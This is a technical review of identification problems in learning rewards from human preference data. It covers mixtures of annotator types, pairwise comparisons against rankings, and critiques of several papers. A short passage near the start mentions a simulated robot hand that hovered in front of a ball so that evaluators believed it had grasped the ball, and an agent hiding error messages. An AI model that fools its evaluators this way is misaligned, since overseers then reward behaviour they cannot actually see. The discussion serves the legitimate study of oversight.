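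Nobody will know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that, when no ambiguity remains, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred totals. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives a related bound for a learner whose own beliefs about what happened are inexact.

It is also unrealistic to assume that people assign a probability to every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of features instead. In a well-known case, a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and people watching a video thought it had grasped the ball. If the learner knows that they believed this, it can attribute their approval to grasping rather than hovering. The ambiguity disappears if people's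 beliefs across all observations are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. For example, people who sometimes see that an agent has turned off error messages can reveal how much they mind, and the learner can apply this to cases where they can't see it.

The learner doesn't need the person's exact list of features. A broader model works if it can represent every reward and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows, and if people's beliefs are still varied enough to determine the reward within it. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their work is theoretical and they don't test this.

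### Restrictions that restore identification

Proposition 3 is so strong because it lets attention and defaults take any value for any pair. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the log odds are proportional to the reward gaps, so complete pairwise data determine the reward up to a constant and a scale. Developers can also design the comparisons so that some restrictions hold. If they show each pair in both orders, a preference for the first position raises the log odds of *a* in one order and lowers them by the same amount in the other, so averaging the two log odds removes its effect. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of a preference for length, because an answer's length is the same in both orders.

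Economists face the same problem when they infer people's preferences from their behaviour. With ten states and three actions, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts 321 unknowns in a person's rewards, patience and beliefs about what each action does, but their behaviour provides only 20 independent numbers. Economists usually assume some of the unknown values. They can also change the circumstances and watch how behaviour changes. Observing someone in two environments where the same actions have sufficiently different effects can determine the rewards up to a constant.

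A similar experiment could help with attention. Suppose 60% of people choose *a* after a quick look, but only 45% do when they have time to read carefully. If careful reading changes only how much attention they pay, then *b* must be better, because more attention moved the choices towards it. The conclusion holds even if careful reading also weakens the default, as long as it doesn't reverse the default. The learner doesn't need to know either level of attention. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* calls for experiments on evaluation time, access to information and AI assistance, but doesn't run any.

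A restriction needs justification, which choice data often can't provide. In the example where people favoured length, the assumption of no defaults passed the odds test but gave the wrong order. A developer who suspected this bias could have people compare answers of equal length, or pad a short answer without changing its content and see whether it wins more often.

Some decisions don't require a unique reward. According to the economics paper, every reward that fits the data gives the same answer for certain predictions about behaviour in new circumstances, so a developer could rely on those predictions and collect more information about the rest. This helps somewhat when evaluators see only part of what happened, since the rewards that fit may still agree about many policies. With unrestricted defaults, they agree about nothing, because every possible ranking of the outputs fits the data.

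## Whether the failures are typical or exceptional

Some of these failures depend on a coincidence. For example, pooled pairwise answers completely hide a disagreement when half the people have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half, but few real populations will be so balanced. A developer needs to know whether identification usually fails or fails only in special cases like this.

The clearest results are for populations with a few annotator types, each with its own reward and share of the people. With two types, pairwise data fail only by coincidence if people compare at least five outputs, but almost always if they compare four or fewer. Researchers know much less about larger numbers of types.

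The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes strict from generic identification. Under strict identification, the data determine the rewards and shares for every possible population, apart from the order in which we list the types. Generic identification allows exceptions if they have measure zero, so a population with rewards and shares drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being an exception.

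### Full rankings that don't reveal the types

Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, study populations with k types that follow the Plackett–Luce model. They prove that when k is at least 2, even complete rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer outputs do not strictly identify the types. For example, three outputs are too few for two types, and five are too few for three.

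Their proof gives a recipe for examples. In these two populations, every type likes B and C equally:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger type | 70% of people, who rank A first 30% of the time | 80% of people, who rank A first 50% of the time |
| Smaller type | 30% of people, who rank A first 70% of the time | 20% of people, who rank A first 10% of the time |
| How often A comes first, second, third | 42%, 30%, 28% | 42%, 30%, 28% |

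The two types have exact shares of 39/56 and 17/56 in the first population, and 45/56 and 11/56 in the second. Because B and C are interchangeable, the probability of a ranking depends only on A's position, so each of the six rankings is equally common in both populations. Yet the larger type likes A slightly less than B or C in the first population and clearly more in the second. A's average reward exceeds B's by 0.36 in the first population and 0.26 in the second.

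The proof of the general result uses 2k types that like all outputs other than A equally. With *m* outputs, A has *m* possible positions, so *m* probabilities describe each type. There are more types than probabilities, so we can find positive and negative weights for the types that make the weighted sum of their probabilities zero for every ranking. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two populations that produce the same rankings.

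Each population must also have exactly k types, since otherwise one would have more than k. Zhao and colleagues therefore give explicit weights whose signs alternate when the types are sorted by how much they like A. This is why the example puts the 30% and 70% types in one population and the 10% and 50% types in the other.

The theorem affects a published analysis. Gormley and Murphy (2008) fitted four types to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election and interpreted the types as voting blocs. Zhao and colleagues point out that quite different blocs might fit the rankings equally well, although they don't show that any do.

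### When full rankings are enough

With two types, rankings of four or more outputs are enough for strict identification. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that 2k outputs are enough for any larger number of types. They prove generic identification for many more types, provided that there are at least six outputs and

k ≤ ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial.

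| Outputs ranked | Strict identification fails with | Generic identification holds with |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 or more types | up to 2 types |
| 8 | 5 or more types | up to 6 types |
| 10 | 6 or more types | up to 24 types |
| 12 | 7 or more types | up to 120 types |

With ten outputs and 20 types, for example, some populations are impossible to tell apart, but they have measure zero.

The proof divides the outputs into three groups, so ten outputs become two groups of four and one group of two. Under the Plackett–Luce model, how a person of a given type ranks one group is independent of how they rank the others. One ranking therefore provides three observations of the same person's type, which are independent given that type. A known theorem shows that three such observations generically identify the types if each has enough possible values, and a group of four outputs has 24 possible orders.

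This proof can't work for anonymous pairs, because each answer gives only one clue about the person who gave it.

### Two types from pairs alone

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (2022) that complete pairwise data generically identify two Bradley–Terry types when there are at least five outputs. The learner doesn't need to know how common each type is or which answers came from the same person.

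With *n* outputs, each of the two types has n − 1 independent reward differences, and the share of the first type is also unknown, which makes 2n − 1 unknowns. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five is the smallest number of outputs that gives at least as many pairs as unknowns.

| Outputs | Pair probabilities | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 6 | 15 | 11 |

Failure is typical for two-type populations with four outputs. There are fewer equations than unknowns, so nearly every such population has the same pair probabilities as infinitely many others.

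Five outputs give enough equations, but the equations could still have several solutions. Every population has at least two solutions, because swapping the labels of the two types gives another. Zhang and colleagues used algebra software to check one population and found only those two. They then proved that the number of solutions is the same for all populations except a set of measure zero. Each additional output adds two unknowns, and its comparisons with the other outputs generically determine them.

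Best-of-three choices generically identify two types from four outputs. Four outputs form four sets of three, and each set provides two independent probabilities, so there are eight equations for seven unknowns.

The exceptions for pairs include all populations with two exactly opposite types, whatever their shares, because opposite preferences cancel out in pooled answers.

Pairwise data always fail when people's utilities follow a joint normal distribution, as Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved. We can see why if each person's reward is a weighted sum of features. Two types cancel only by coincidence, but in a normal distribution some people have nearly every possible set of weights, including the opposites of everyone else's. So part of the population always cancels out, and replacing those people with others who also cancel doesn't change the data. Whether failure is typical depends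 on whether people fall into a few distinct types or vary continuously.

### An example in which triples fail

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, give an example that rankings of three outputs can't resolve. Everyone in these two populations ranks four outputs without error:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the people | A, B, C, D | A, B, D, C |
| The other half | B, A, D, C | B, A, C, D |

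In each population, everyone prefers both A and B to both C and D, half the people prefer A to B, and half prefer C to D. The populations differ only in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. No ranking of three outputs can show this difference, because it leaves out at least one of the four.

Asking people to pick the best of all four doesn't help either, because half would pick A and half would pick B in both populations, and nobody would reveal a preference between C and D. A full ranking would work, and so would asking the same person to compare A with B and C with D. *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (Kumar, 2026) studies what one person's choices reveal about that person's ranking. In its terms, those two questions are the smallest set that reveals both preferences and nothing else. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) makes a similar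 point about choices under risk, where recording a person's choices from several menus together can identify preferences that recording them separately cannot.

Triples are enough for correlated normal utilities because a normal distribution has no separate four-way information. The averages and covariances determine everything else. In particular, if A, B, C and D stand for a person's utilities,

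Cov(A − B, C − D) = ½ [Var(A − D) + Var(B − C) − Var(A − C) − Var(B − D)]

The left side measures whether people who prefer A to B also tend to prefer C to D. The right side contains only the spreads of gaps between two outputs, and three-way choices determine those spreads up to a common scale. Li and colleagues' example allows any mix of rankings, so knowing how people choose within every set of three doesn't determine how their choices in different sets are related.

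The example also depends on people never making mistakes. Suppose each person instead follows the Plackett–Luce model, with rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the outputs in the order shown in the table. People then choose A over C 88% of the time and A over D 84% of the time in the first population, while in the second population these two figures are reversed. Pairs alone can now tell the two populations apart, and about 350 answers to one question would make the difference clear. If the rewards were ten times as large, mistakes would be so rare that this would take about 180,000 answers. (With only four outputs, other two-type populations could still match either one.)

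Economists have long known about the general problem. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) credits Peter Fishburn (1998) with showing that choice data generally don't determine how common each ranking is in a population. It also describes restrictions that solve the problem. For example, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2006) showed that choices among lotteries determine the whole distribution of preferences if everyone maximises expected utility. Lotteries can therefore help with disagreement between people as well as with magnitude. But the 2020 paper shows that the ambiguity can return when people don't maximise expected utility.

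### A bound on outputs or on ranking length?

MoPLEx is a method for training a separate language model for each annotator type. To justify it, Li and colleagues cite the 2016 theorem as showing that rankings of length *m* can't identify *k* types when *m* is at most 2*k* − 1. In the theorem, however, *m* is the total number of outputs, and everyone ranks all of them. Ranking length can be smaller than that total, since a dataset could contain ten outputs and ask each person to rank only three.

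Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, prove that rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer outputs at a time do not strictly identify k types, however many outputs there are in total. Rankings of four outputs at a time strictly identify two types, as do choices of the best output from every set of two, three and four outputs. They leave strict identification of three or more types open.

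Li and colleagues' statement about length is correct only in the strict sense that pairs fail for some populations with two types. Zhang and colleagues prove that these populations have measure zero once there are five outputs, so the strict bound alone doesn't show that short comparisons are useless to a developer.

### Adding responses that nobody ranked

When the rankings are too short by this bound, MoPLEx lengthens them. A base language model writes extra responses to each prompt, and the algorithm places them below all the responses that people ranked, without ordering them among themselves. The probability of each choice in the ranking then becomes

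exp(r(a)) / (sum of exp(r(x)) over the ranked responses that remain + sum of exp(r(g)) over the generated responses)

Having an algorithm add responses to the bottom of each ranking can't solve the identification problem, because it adds no human judgment. If two populations produce the same rankings, the rankings will still match after the algorithm adds the same kind of text to each. In the example with A, B, C and D, the two populations would still give the same data if people ranked only three outputs at a time. The extra responses also barely restrict the fit. Because they always lose, the fit improves as their rewards fall, and lower rewards bring the formula closer to the original Plackett–Luce formula.

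Li and colleagues offer a proof that the longer rankings identify the types if the generated responses have different rewards. The proof uses the probability that people rank a generated response first and the probability that they rank one generated response first and another second. MoPLEx's data never contain such rankings because the algorithm always puts the generated responses last.

The claim is also false for data in which people really do rank the generated responses. Suppose a prompt has two original responses and two generated ones, and people report their top two in order. Suppose also that each type likes three of the responses equally, but feels differently about G, one of the generated ones. Then these populations give the same rankings:

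| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger type | 72% of people, who rank G first 30% of the time | 78% of people, who rank G first 50% of the time |
| Smaller type | 28% of people, who rank G first 70% of the time | 22% of people, who rank G first 10% of the time |

Both populations meet the conditions of Li and colleagues' claim and are an instance of Zhao and Xia's theorem, which also covers rankings of people's top choices. The claim might still hold generically, and having people rank the extra responses would add information.

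Li and colleagues assume that generated responses belong at the bottom. In support, they report that reward models scored over 81% of them below the existing responses and placed none in the top two. They acknowledge that the assumption is approximate. The exceptions may matter most, because a response that one type likes and another dislikes would help separate the types, but the algorithm records it as a loser for both.

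### A synthetic test of ranking length

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of ranking length with artificial data. Each response was a list of integers, one per type, and each type ranked responses by its own integer. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter language model on rankings of two to eight responses, with two, three or four types, and measured how often it assigned a new ranking to the correct type.

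With pairs, the model did little better than guessing when there were three or four types, even after training on 100,000 rankings, and it couldn't fully recover the types even when there were only two. Longer rankings raised accuracy, and Li and colleagues report that the model recovered the types once the rankings had more than 2k responses.

This measure mixes two problems. A learner must work out what the types are, and must then work out which type produced each ranking. Even a learner that knew the types perfectly would often fail to place a person from a single pair, because several types may agree about it. If the integers are independent and have no ties, and the types are equally common, the best possible accuracy is:

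| Types | Guessing | From one pair | From a ranking of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 98% |
| 3 | 33% | 58% | 96% |
| 4 | 25% | 47% | 94% |

Longer rankings would therefore raise accuracy even if pairs identified the types perfectly.

With three and four types, the model did much worse than a learner that knew the types could do from one pair, so it hadn't learned them. The pairs may still have contained enough information to identify the types. The pooled choice rate for a pair depends on how many of the first response's integers are higher than the second's, and it jumps whenever one of these comparisons changes direction. If rewards are weighted sums of the integers, a learner could use the jumps to find the types. The test is therefore better evidence that this training method struggles with pairs than that every method must.

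### What generic identification leaves open

A population can be very close to an exception without being one. Suppose half the people give A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the other half give them −1.8, −0.9 and 0. The two types are nearly opposite, so people choose A over B and B over C only 51.0% of the time, and A over C 51.1% of the time. If everyone instead had the same rewards, and these produced the same first two rates, they would choose A over C 52.0% of the time. Telling 51.1% from 52.0% takes about 13,000 answers. If the second type's rewards were −1.98, −0.99 and 0, the corresponding test would take about 1.2 million.

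More types can make the problem worse. *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models* (2018) studies types whose members' rankings scatter around a central ranking. It proves that learning k types can take at least 1/μᵏ rankings, where μ measures how common and how distinct the types are. If μ is 0.1, that is 100,000 rankings for five types and 10 billion for ten. The ranking model is different, but the result shows that even when the types are identifiable, learning them can take far more data than is available in practice.

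Exceptions of measure zero may also be more common among real people than among randomly drawn rewards. In the examples from Zhao and colleagues' proof, each type is indifferent between all outputs except one. Exact ties have probability zero if rewards are drawn at random from a continuous range, but people who care only about whether an answer is a refusal might be almost indifferent between answers that aren't refusals.

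The number of types is another difficulty, because the theorems assume that the learner knows it or an upper limit on it. With *k* types and *n* outputs, there are *kn* − 1 unknowns. Five outputs provide 10 pair probabilities, which is enough for the 9 unknowns of two types but not for the 14 of three. So even if two types fit a developer's data perfectly, three types might fit too. In general, the pair probabilities match or outnumber the unknowns only when there are at least 2*k* + 1 outputs, so twelve types would need 25. Even that many outputs doesn't guarantee a unique solution, and Zhang and colleagues prove uniqueness only for two types. MoPLEx leaves the number of types for the developer to choose.

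Most language model datasets fall far short of these conditions because they contain only one pair of answers per prompt. With two types, each prompt then adds two unknown reward gaps but only one choice probability, and people can't sensibly compare answers to different prompts to provide the missing information. Identification becomes possible only if the rewards for different prompts are related. If each type's reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features, there are 2*d* + 1 unknowns however many prompts there are, so varied pairs from many prompts could be enough. Zhang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case because it treats each output's reward as a separate unknown. The developer would have to assume that people apply the same weights to every prompt, and would usually have only one recorded choice per pair to check that assumption.

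## Whether larger comparisons improve learned models

A larger comparison can improve a trained model by collecting more judgements per question, but a developer could also get more judgements by asking more pairwise questions. A larger comparison can also supply information that no number of anonymous pairwise answers contains. Only improvements from this new information show that the identification problem matters in practice, and many experiments don't separate them from improvements due to more data.

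### More pairs from each question

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested group questions on six simulated tasks, such as teaching a robot to hop forwards. A simulated person compared either two clips or two groups of up to eight clips. Given two groups, the simulated person chose the one with the higher average reward, with some random error, and skipped the question if the groups' rewards overlapped too much. The program turned each group answer into pairs by matching clips from the winning group with clips from the losing group.

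Pairwise questions produced 400 labelled pairs per run, while group questions produced 1,209 on average. The paper reports that group questions led to a higher final reward in four of the six tasks, although its table of averages shows five. Across all six tasks, the normalised reward was 41% higher with groups, but a gap that large could arise by chance about 11% of the time.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with the same number of pairs for every method, group questions did worst, with an average normalised reward of about 0, compared with 0.58 for pairwise questions. The original advantage of group questions therefore seems to have come from having three times as many pairs.

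Pairs derived from a group question are also less informative than pairs judged separately, because they all come from one judgement and some are wrong. For example, a group with rewards of 5 and 1 has a higher average than a group with 2 and 2, but pairing the 1 with a 2 falsely labels the 1 as better. Turning the answer into pairs also discards the information about averages, so the experiment doesn't test whether mixed groups can reveal magnitudes.

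In another version, the simulated person chose which groups to compare, covering the range from the worst behaviour to the best. This did much better than letting the program choose the groups, and with equal numbers of pairs it scored 0.92. Its lead over ordinary pairwise questions was not statistically significant. The simulated person chose the groups using the true rewards, which a real person could only estimate.

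### Best-of-three choices and correlated preferences

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested a case where pairwise comparisons should fail no matter how many are collected. They simulated people whose utilities followed a joint normal distribution, showed a trained model one person's ranking of four outputs, and had it predict which of two other outputs that person would prefer. The ranking helps only if the model has learned how utilities for different outputs are correlated.

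They trained the correlated model on pairs or on best-of-three choices. They also trained a Bradley–Terry model on pairs. This model ignores correlations and always predicts that the person will choose the more popular output. The table shows median accuracy.

| Average utilities | Correlations | Bradley–Terry, pairs | Correlated model, pairs | Correlated model, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
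| Equal | None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Equal | All +1 or −1 | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Equal | Random | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| Different | None | 70% | 66% | 70% |
| Different | All +1 or −1 | 79% | 95% | 95% |
| Different | Random | 63% | 68% | 71% |

In the second row, the outputs form two camps, and anyone who likes one camp dislikes the other. With eight outputs split into two equal camps, the best possible accuracy is 79%, because outputs in the same camp have the same utility and a model can only guess between them. Best-of-three training reached that level, while pairwise training did no better than guessing.

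But when the average utilities differed, pairwise training was also 95% accurate with the same kind of correlations. Eight outputs give only 28 pair probabilities for 34 unknowns, so pairwise data still can't identify the correlations exactly. They can narrow the correlations down, though, unless every pair probability is 50%. A reward model can therefore predict well even when the data don't identify its parameters.

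When there were no correlations to find, the correlated model trained on pairs scored 66%, below Bradley–Terry's 70%, because it learned correlations that didn't exist.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues repeated the test on real rankings of sushi and real ratings of jokes and films. Best-of-three training beat pairwise training of the same correlated model in all 16 combinations of dataset and model inputs they report, by between 1 and 5 percentage points. But the median accuracy of the model trained on best-of-three choices matched that of the plain Bradley–Terry model to the nearest point in 14 cases, and was 2 points higher in one and 1 point lower in another. They attribute the small difference from Bradley–Terry to some items being much more popular than others, which Bradley–Terry can learn from pairs.

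The improvement from 66% to 68% was on the only dataset in which every person ranked every item. So for predicting choices, the best way to use pairwise data was to ignore correlations, and best-of-three data added very little.

Correlations matter more when a developer has to choose several items together. In a further experiment, each model was used to choose a sushi menu of a fixed size that would maximise average utility if each person ate their favourite item on it. For a menu of one, every model gave fatty tuna. For a menu of two, Bradley–Terry added another kind of tuna, whereas the best-of-three model gave sea urchin and tuna. Sea urchin is divisive, and people who like it tend not to like tuna, so including it serves people who would not benefit from a second kind of tuna. The correlated model trained on pairs gave eel and fatty tuna.

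The two-item and three-item menus from the best-of-three model included the favourite sushi of more people in the test data. This measure doesn't show how much those people gained, since someone's second choice may be almost as good as their first. The closest equivalent for a language model is offering a user several answers to choose from, where two similar answers are not much more useful than one.

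### Finding types of people

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the case in which opposite preferences cancel out. They used 990 phrases about behaviour, such as "act wild and crazy", each scored on one of five personality traits. They simulated three types of people. Two types, each 30% of the population, had exactly opposite preferences, and the third type made up the remaining 40%. Each simulated person answered one question by choosing the phrase that suited them best from a set of two or three.

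The researchers trained a separate model for each type with EM-DPO, their algorithm for discovering types. They then scored each type using whichever model served it best. The last column weights the types by how common they are.

| Method | Type 1 | Type 2, opposite of type 1 | Type 3 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% | 58.0% |
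| DPO, one model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% | 58.0% |
| DPO, types known in advance | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% | 74.4% |

With pairs, discovering types gave no overall improvement over using one model for everyone. With three options, accuracy rose for the two opposite types, as the theory predicts, but fell slightly for type 3. The overall gain was 2.4 points, in a population designed to make pairs fail. Some of that gain may come from more data, since picking the best of three gives two judgements instead of one. The much higher scores in the last row also reflect a larger training set.

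Robotics researchers had tried rankings for a similar purpose several years earlier. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The fruit shelf is full, another shelf holds cooked meals, and the emptiest one is for toys, so people disagree about where the banana should go. A robot that learns a single reward from everyone's answers is likely to fail.

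They point out that recording who gave each answer may not solve this, because one person can have several rewards. A driver who is usually timid may drive aggressively when in a hurry. Their method learns several rewards from anonymous rankings and chooses each new question to be as informative as possible. They tested it on a simulated lunar lander and a real robot with users who had different preferences, and reported that it needed less data than the alternatives they adapted for comparison.

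Myers and colleagues chose rankings because the 2016 theorem on mixtures implied that pairwise comparisons could fail to identify a mixture. The later proof that pairwise comparisons generically identify mixtures of two types weakens that reason, but learning from rankings may still take fewer questions.

### Results from MoPLEx

Li and colleagues report much larger improvements for MoPLEx, which trains one model per type and adds generated responses to the bottom of each ranking. Their main test used 3,612 rankings from UltraFeedback, a dataset that ranks four responses to each prompt. The types in this test were four judging criteria (helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness) rather than different people.

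MoPLEx matched 70.9% of rankings to the right criterion. EM-DPO and two other methods that learn several Bradley–Terry models matched about 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. MoPLEx also correctly predicted the order of 75.0% of pairs of responses, compared with 60.6% for the best of those three methods and 58.2% for DPO.

To find out where the improvement came from, they removed one part of the method at a time:

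| Version | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Full method | 75.0% |
| Rankings split into pairs | 71.6% |
| No generated responses | 70.7% |
| One model instead of four | 65.5% |

Splitting the rankings into pairs lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Results varied by almost 3 points between training runs, and there were only three runs, so this is weak evidence that whole rankings helped. Even with the rankings split, MoPLEx was 11 points more accurate than the best competing method that also learned several Bradley–Terry models. Most of its lead must therefore come from something other than using whole rankings.

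The second test used PERSONA, a dataset of pairwise comparisons labelled with 12 demographic profiles. MoPLEx predicted 76.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 57.7% for DPO. Accuracy kept rising until the program had extended each pair to a ranking of 26 responses. Nobody had ranked more than two of the responses in each list, so the result shows that adding generated text can help training, but doesn't show that asking people to rank more responses helps.

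MoPLEx also matched 57.1% of the PERSONA comparisons to the right profile, which is more than the choices alone should allow. A pairwise answer has only two possible outcomes, so if the 12 profiles are equally common and see the same kinds of text, no method can match more than 2 in 12, or 17%, correctly. The rest of the accuracy probably comes from other information, such as differences in the texts each profile compared.

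### Splitting rankings into pairs

Developers often split rankings into pairs to use ordinary Bradley–Terry training. A ranking of K outputs produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine outputs produce 36 pairs.

Zhu and colleagues prove that if everyone shares one reward and follows the Plackett–Luce model, splitting rankings into pairs loses only some efficiency. The loss arises because the fit treats the pairs as separate answers. Four outputs can be ranked in only 24 ways, but separate answers to their six pairs can combine in 64 ways, some of which form cycles.

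In their simulations, which used up to 500 rankings of four or nine outputs, both methods converged, and the full rankings gave the smaller error. The gap was larger for rankings of nine.

If annotators differ, splitting rankings into pairs can lose information that more pairwise data can't recover, such as whether people are indifferent or have opposite rankings. Rankings of four outputs provide 23 independent probabilities, but pairs of those outputs provide only six.

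### When irrelevant options affect the reward

Fitting larger comparisons with the wrong model can be worse than using pairs. The Plackett–Luce model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding an option never changes the odds between two others. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue that this assumption is false for text because many answers are near copies of one another and split votes, like the two red buses in the earlier example.

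One experiment tested the effect with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. There were two training sets of 800 questions each, one with a concise and an informative answer to each question, and the other with one concise answer and three informative ones.

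The reward model trained on two answers per question predicted the annotators' choice on new pairs about 70% of the time. The model trained on four answers per question was right less than half the time because it usually gave the concise answer a higher reward.

When there are three similar informative answers, the 70% of people who want one split their votes, so each informative answer gets about 23% while the concise answer gets 30%. A Plackett–Luce model fits these shares by giving the concise answer the highest reward.

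Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice into pairs might be more robust, but this doesn't help here if the developer pairs the winner with each loser. Out of 100 people, the 30 who choose the concise answer produce 90 pairs in its favour, because it is paired with three informative answers. The 70 who choose an informative answer produce only 70 pairs against the concise one, because each winner is paired with it once. Full rankings avoid the problem, because people who want an informative answer rank all three above the concise one.

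The next table shows what each approach would learn with unlimited data, if people are indifferent between answers of the same kind.

| Data | Fitted model | Predicted chance that people choose an informative answer over a concise one |
|---|---|---|
| One answer of each kind | Bradley–Terry | 70% |
| Best of four | Plackett–Luce | 44% |
| Best of four, split into pairs | Bradley–Terry | 44% |
| Full ranking of four | Plackett–Luce | 80% |
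| Full ranking of four, split into pairs | Bradley–Terry | 70% |

The true figure is 70%. Splitting full rankings into pairs gives the right answer here, while fitting them whole with Plackett–Luce exaggerates the majority. Zhu and colleagues' advice to fit whole rankings therefore depends on the model being correct. Keeping rankings whole is useful when the model allows for types or correlations, but can make the estimate worse when it doesn't.

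Xu and colleagues also prove when this failure happens. Suppose every answer is one of two kinds, and a fraction q of the original model's answers are of the more popular kind. With n answers per question, the popular kind's average share of the questions that contain both kinds is

F(q) = (q − qⁿ) / (1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ)

If n is at least 3 and the fraction of people who prefer the popular kind is below F(q), the fit gives that kind the lower reward. For example, if the original model writes the popular kind 80% of the time and each question has four answers, F is 66%, so a kind that 60% of people prefer would get the lower reward. With two answers, F is always 50%, so the kind that most people prefer gets the higher reward.

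A model that already writes what most people want is therefore at greater risk, because it fills the comparisons with similar answers that compete. In simulations with a 60% majority, training on larger comparison sets led the language model to consistently produce the less popular kind of answer. More data made this worse by increasing confidence in the wrong reward.

### The effort of larger questions

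An annotator who ranks four answers reads four texts and provides six pairwise judgements. Showing the same six pairs as separate questions would mean displaying twelve texts. Ranking can therefore save a lot of reading when answers are long, although the annotator still has to make up to five comparisons to put four answers in order. The six judgements are less informative than six separate ones, because misreading one answer can make three of them wrong.

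Kompatscher and colleagues measured the effort directly with ten people who used reinforcement learning in their work. Each person spent 21 minutes comparing pairs of clips of the hopping robot and 21 minutes using an interface that arranged all the clips by similarity and let them compare groups.

| | Pairwise interface | Group interface |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, judged by the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
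| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

The group interface produced 86.7% more labelled pairs in the same time, and it led to a better robot in seven of the ten cases. The difference in reward was not statistically significant with so few people. Comparing the interfaces at equal labelling time is more useful to a developer than comparing them at equal numbers of pairs. But participants could also browse the clips and choose what to compare, so the study doesn't show how much the groups themselves helped.

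Participants rated the group interface as more efficient and more useful, but harder to use. The participant who trained the best robot said it allowed more comparisons at once but was "more cognitively demanding". Kompatscher and colleagues warn that it also lets a careless user produce more bad labels, and they recommend showing fewer than 200 clips per round.

People can also rank only a limited number of options well. Zhu and colleagues cite psychological research on people's limited capacity to store and process information, including a 2003 recommendation to compare no more than seven options. Best-of-three questions are well within that limit, but the rankings of nine in their own simulations exceed it. The limit may be lower for long answers, since an annotator has to remember each one while reading the others.
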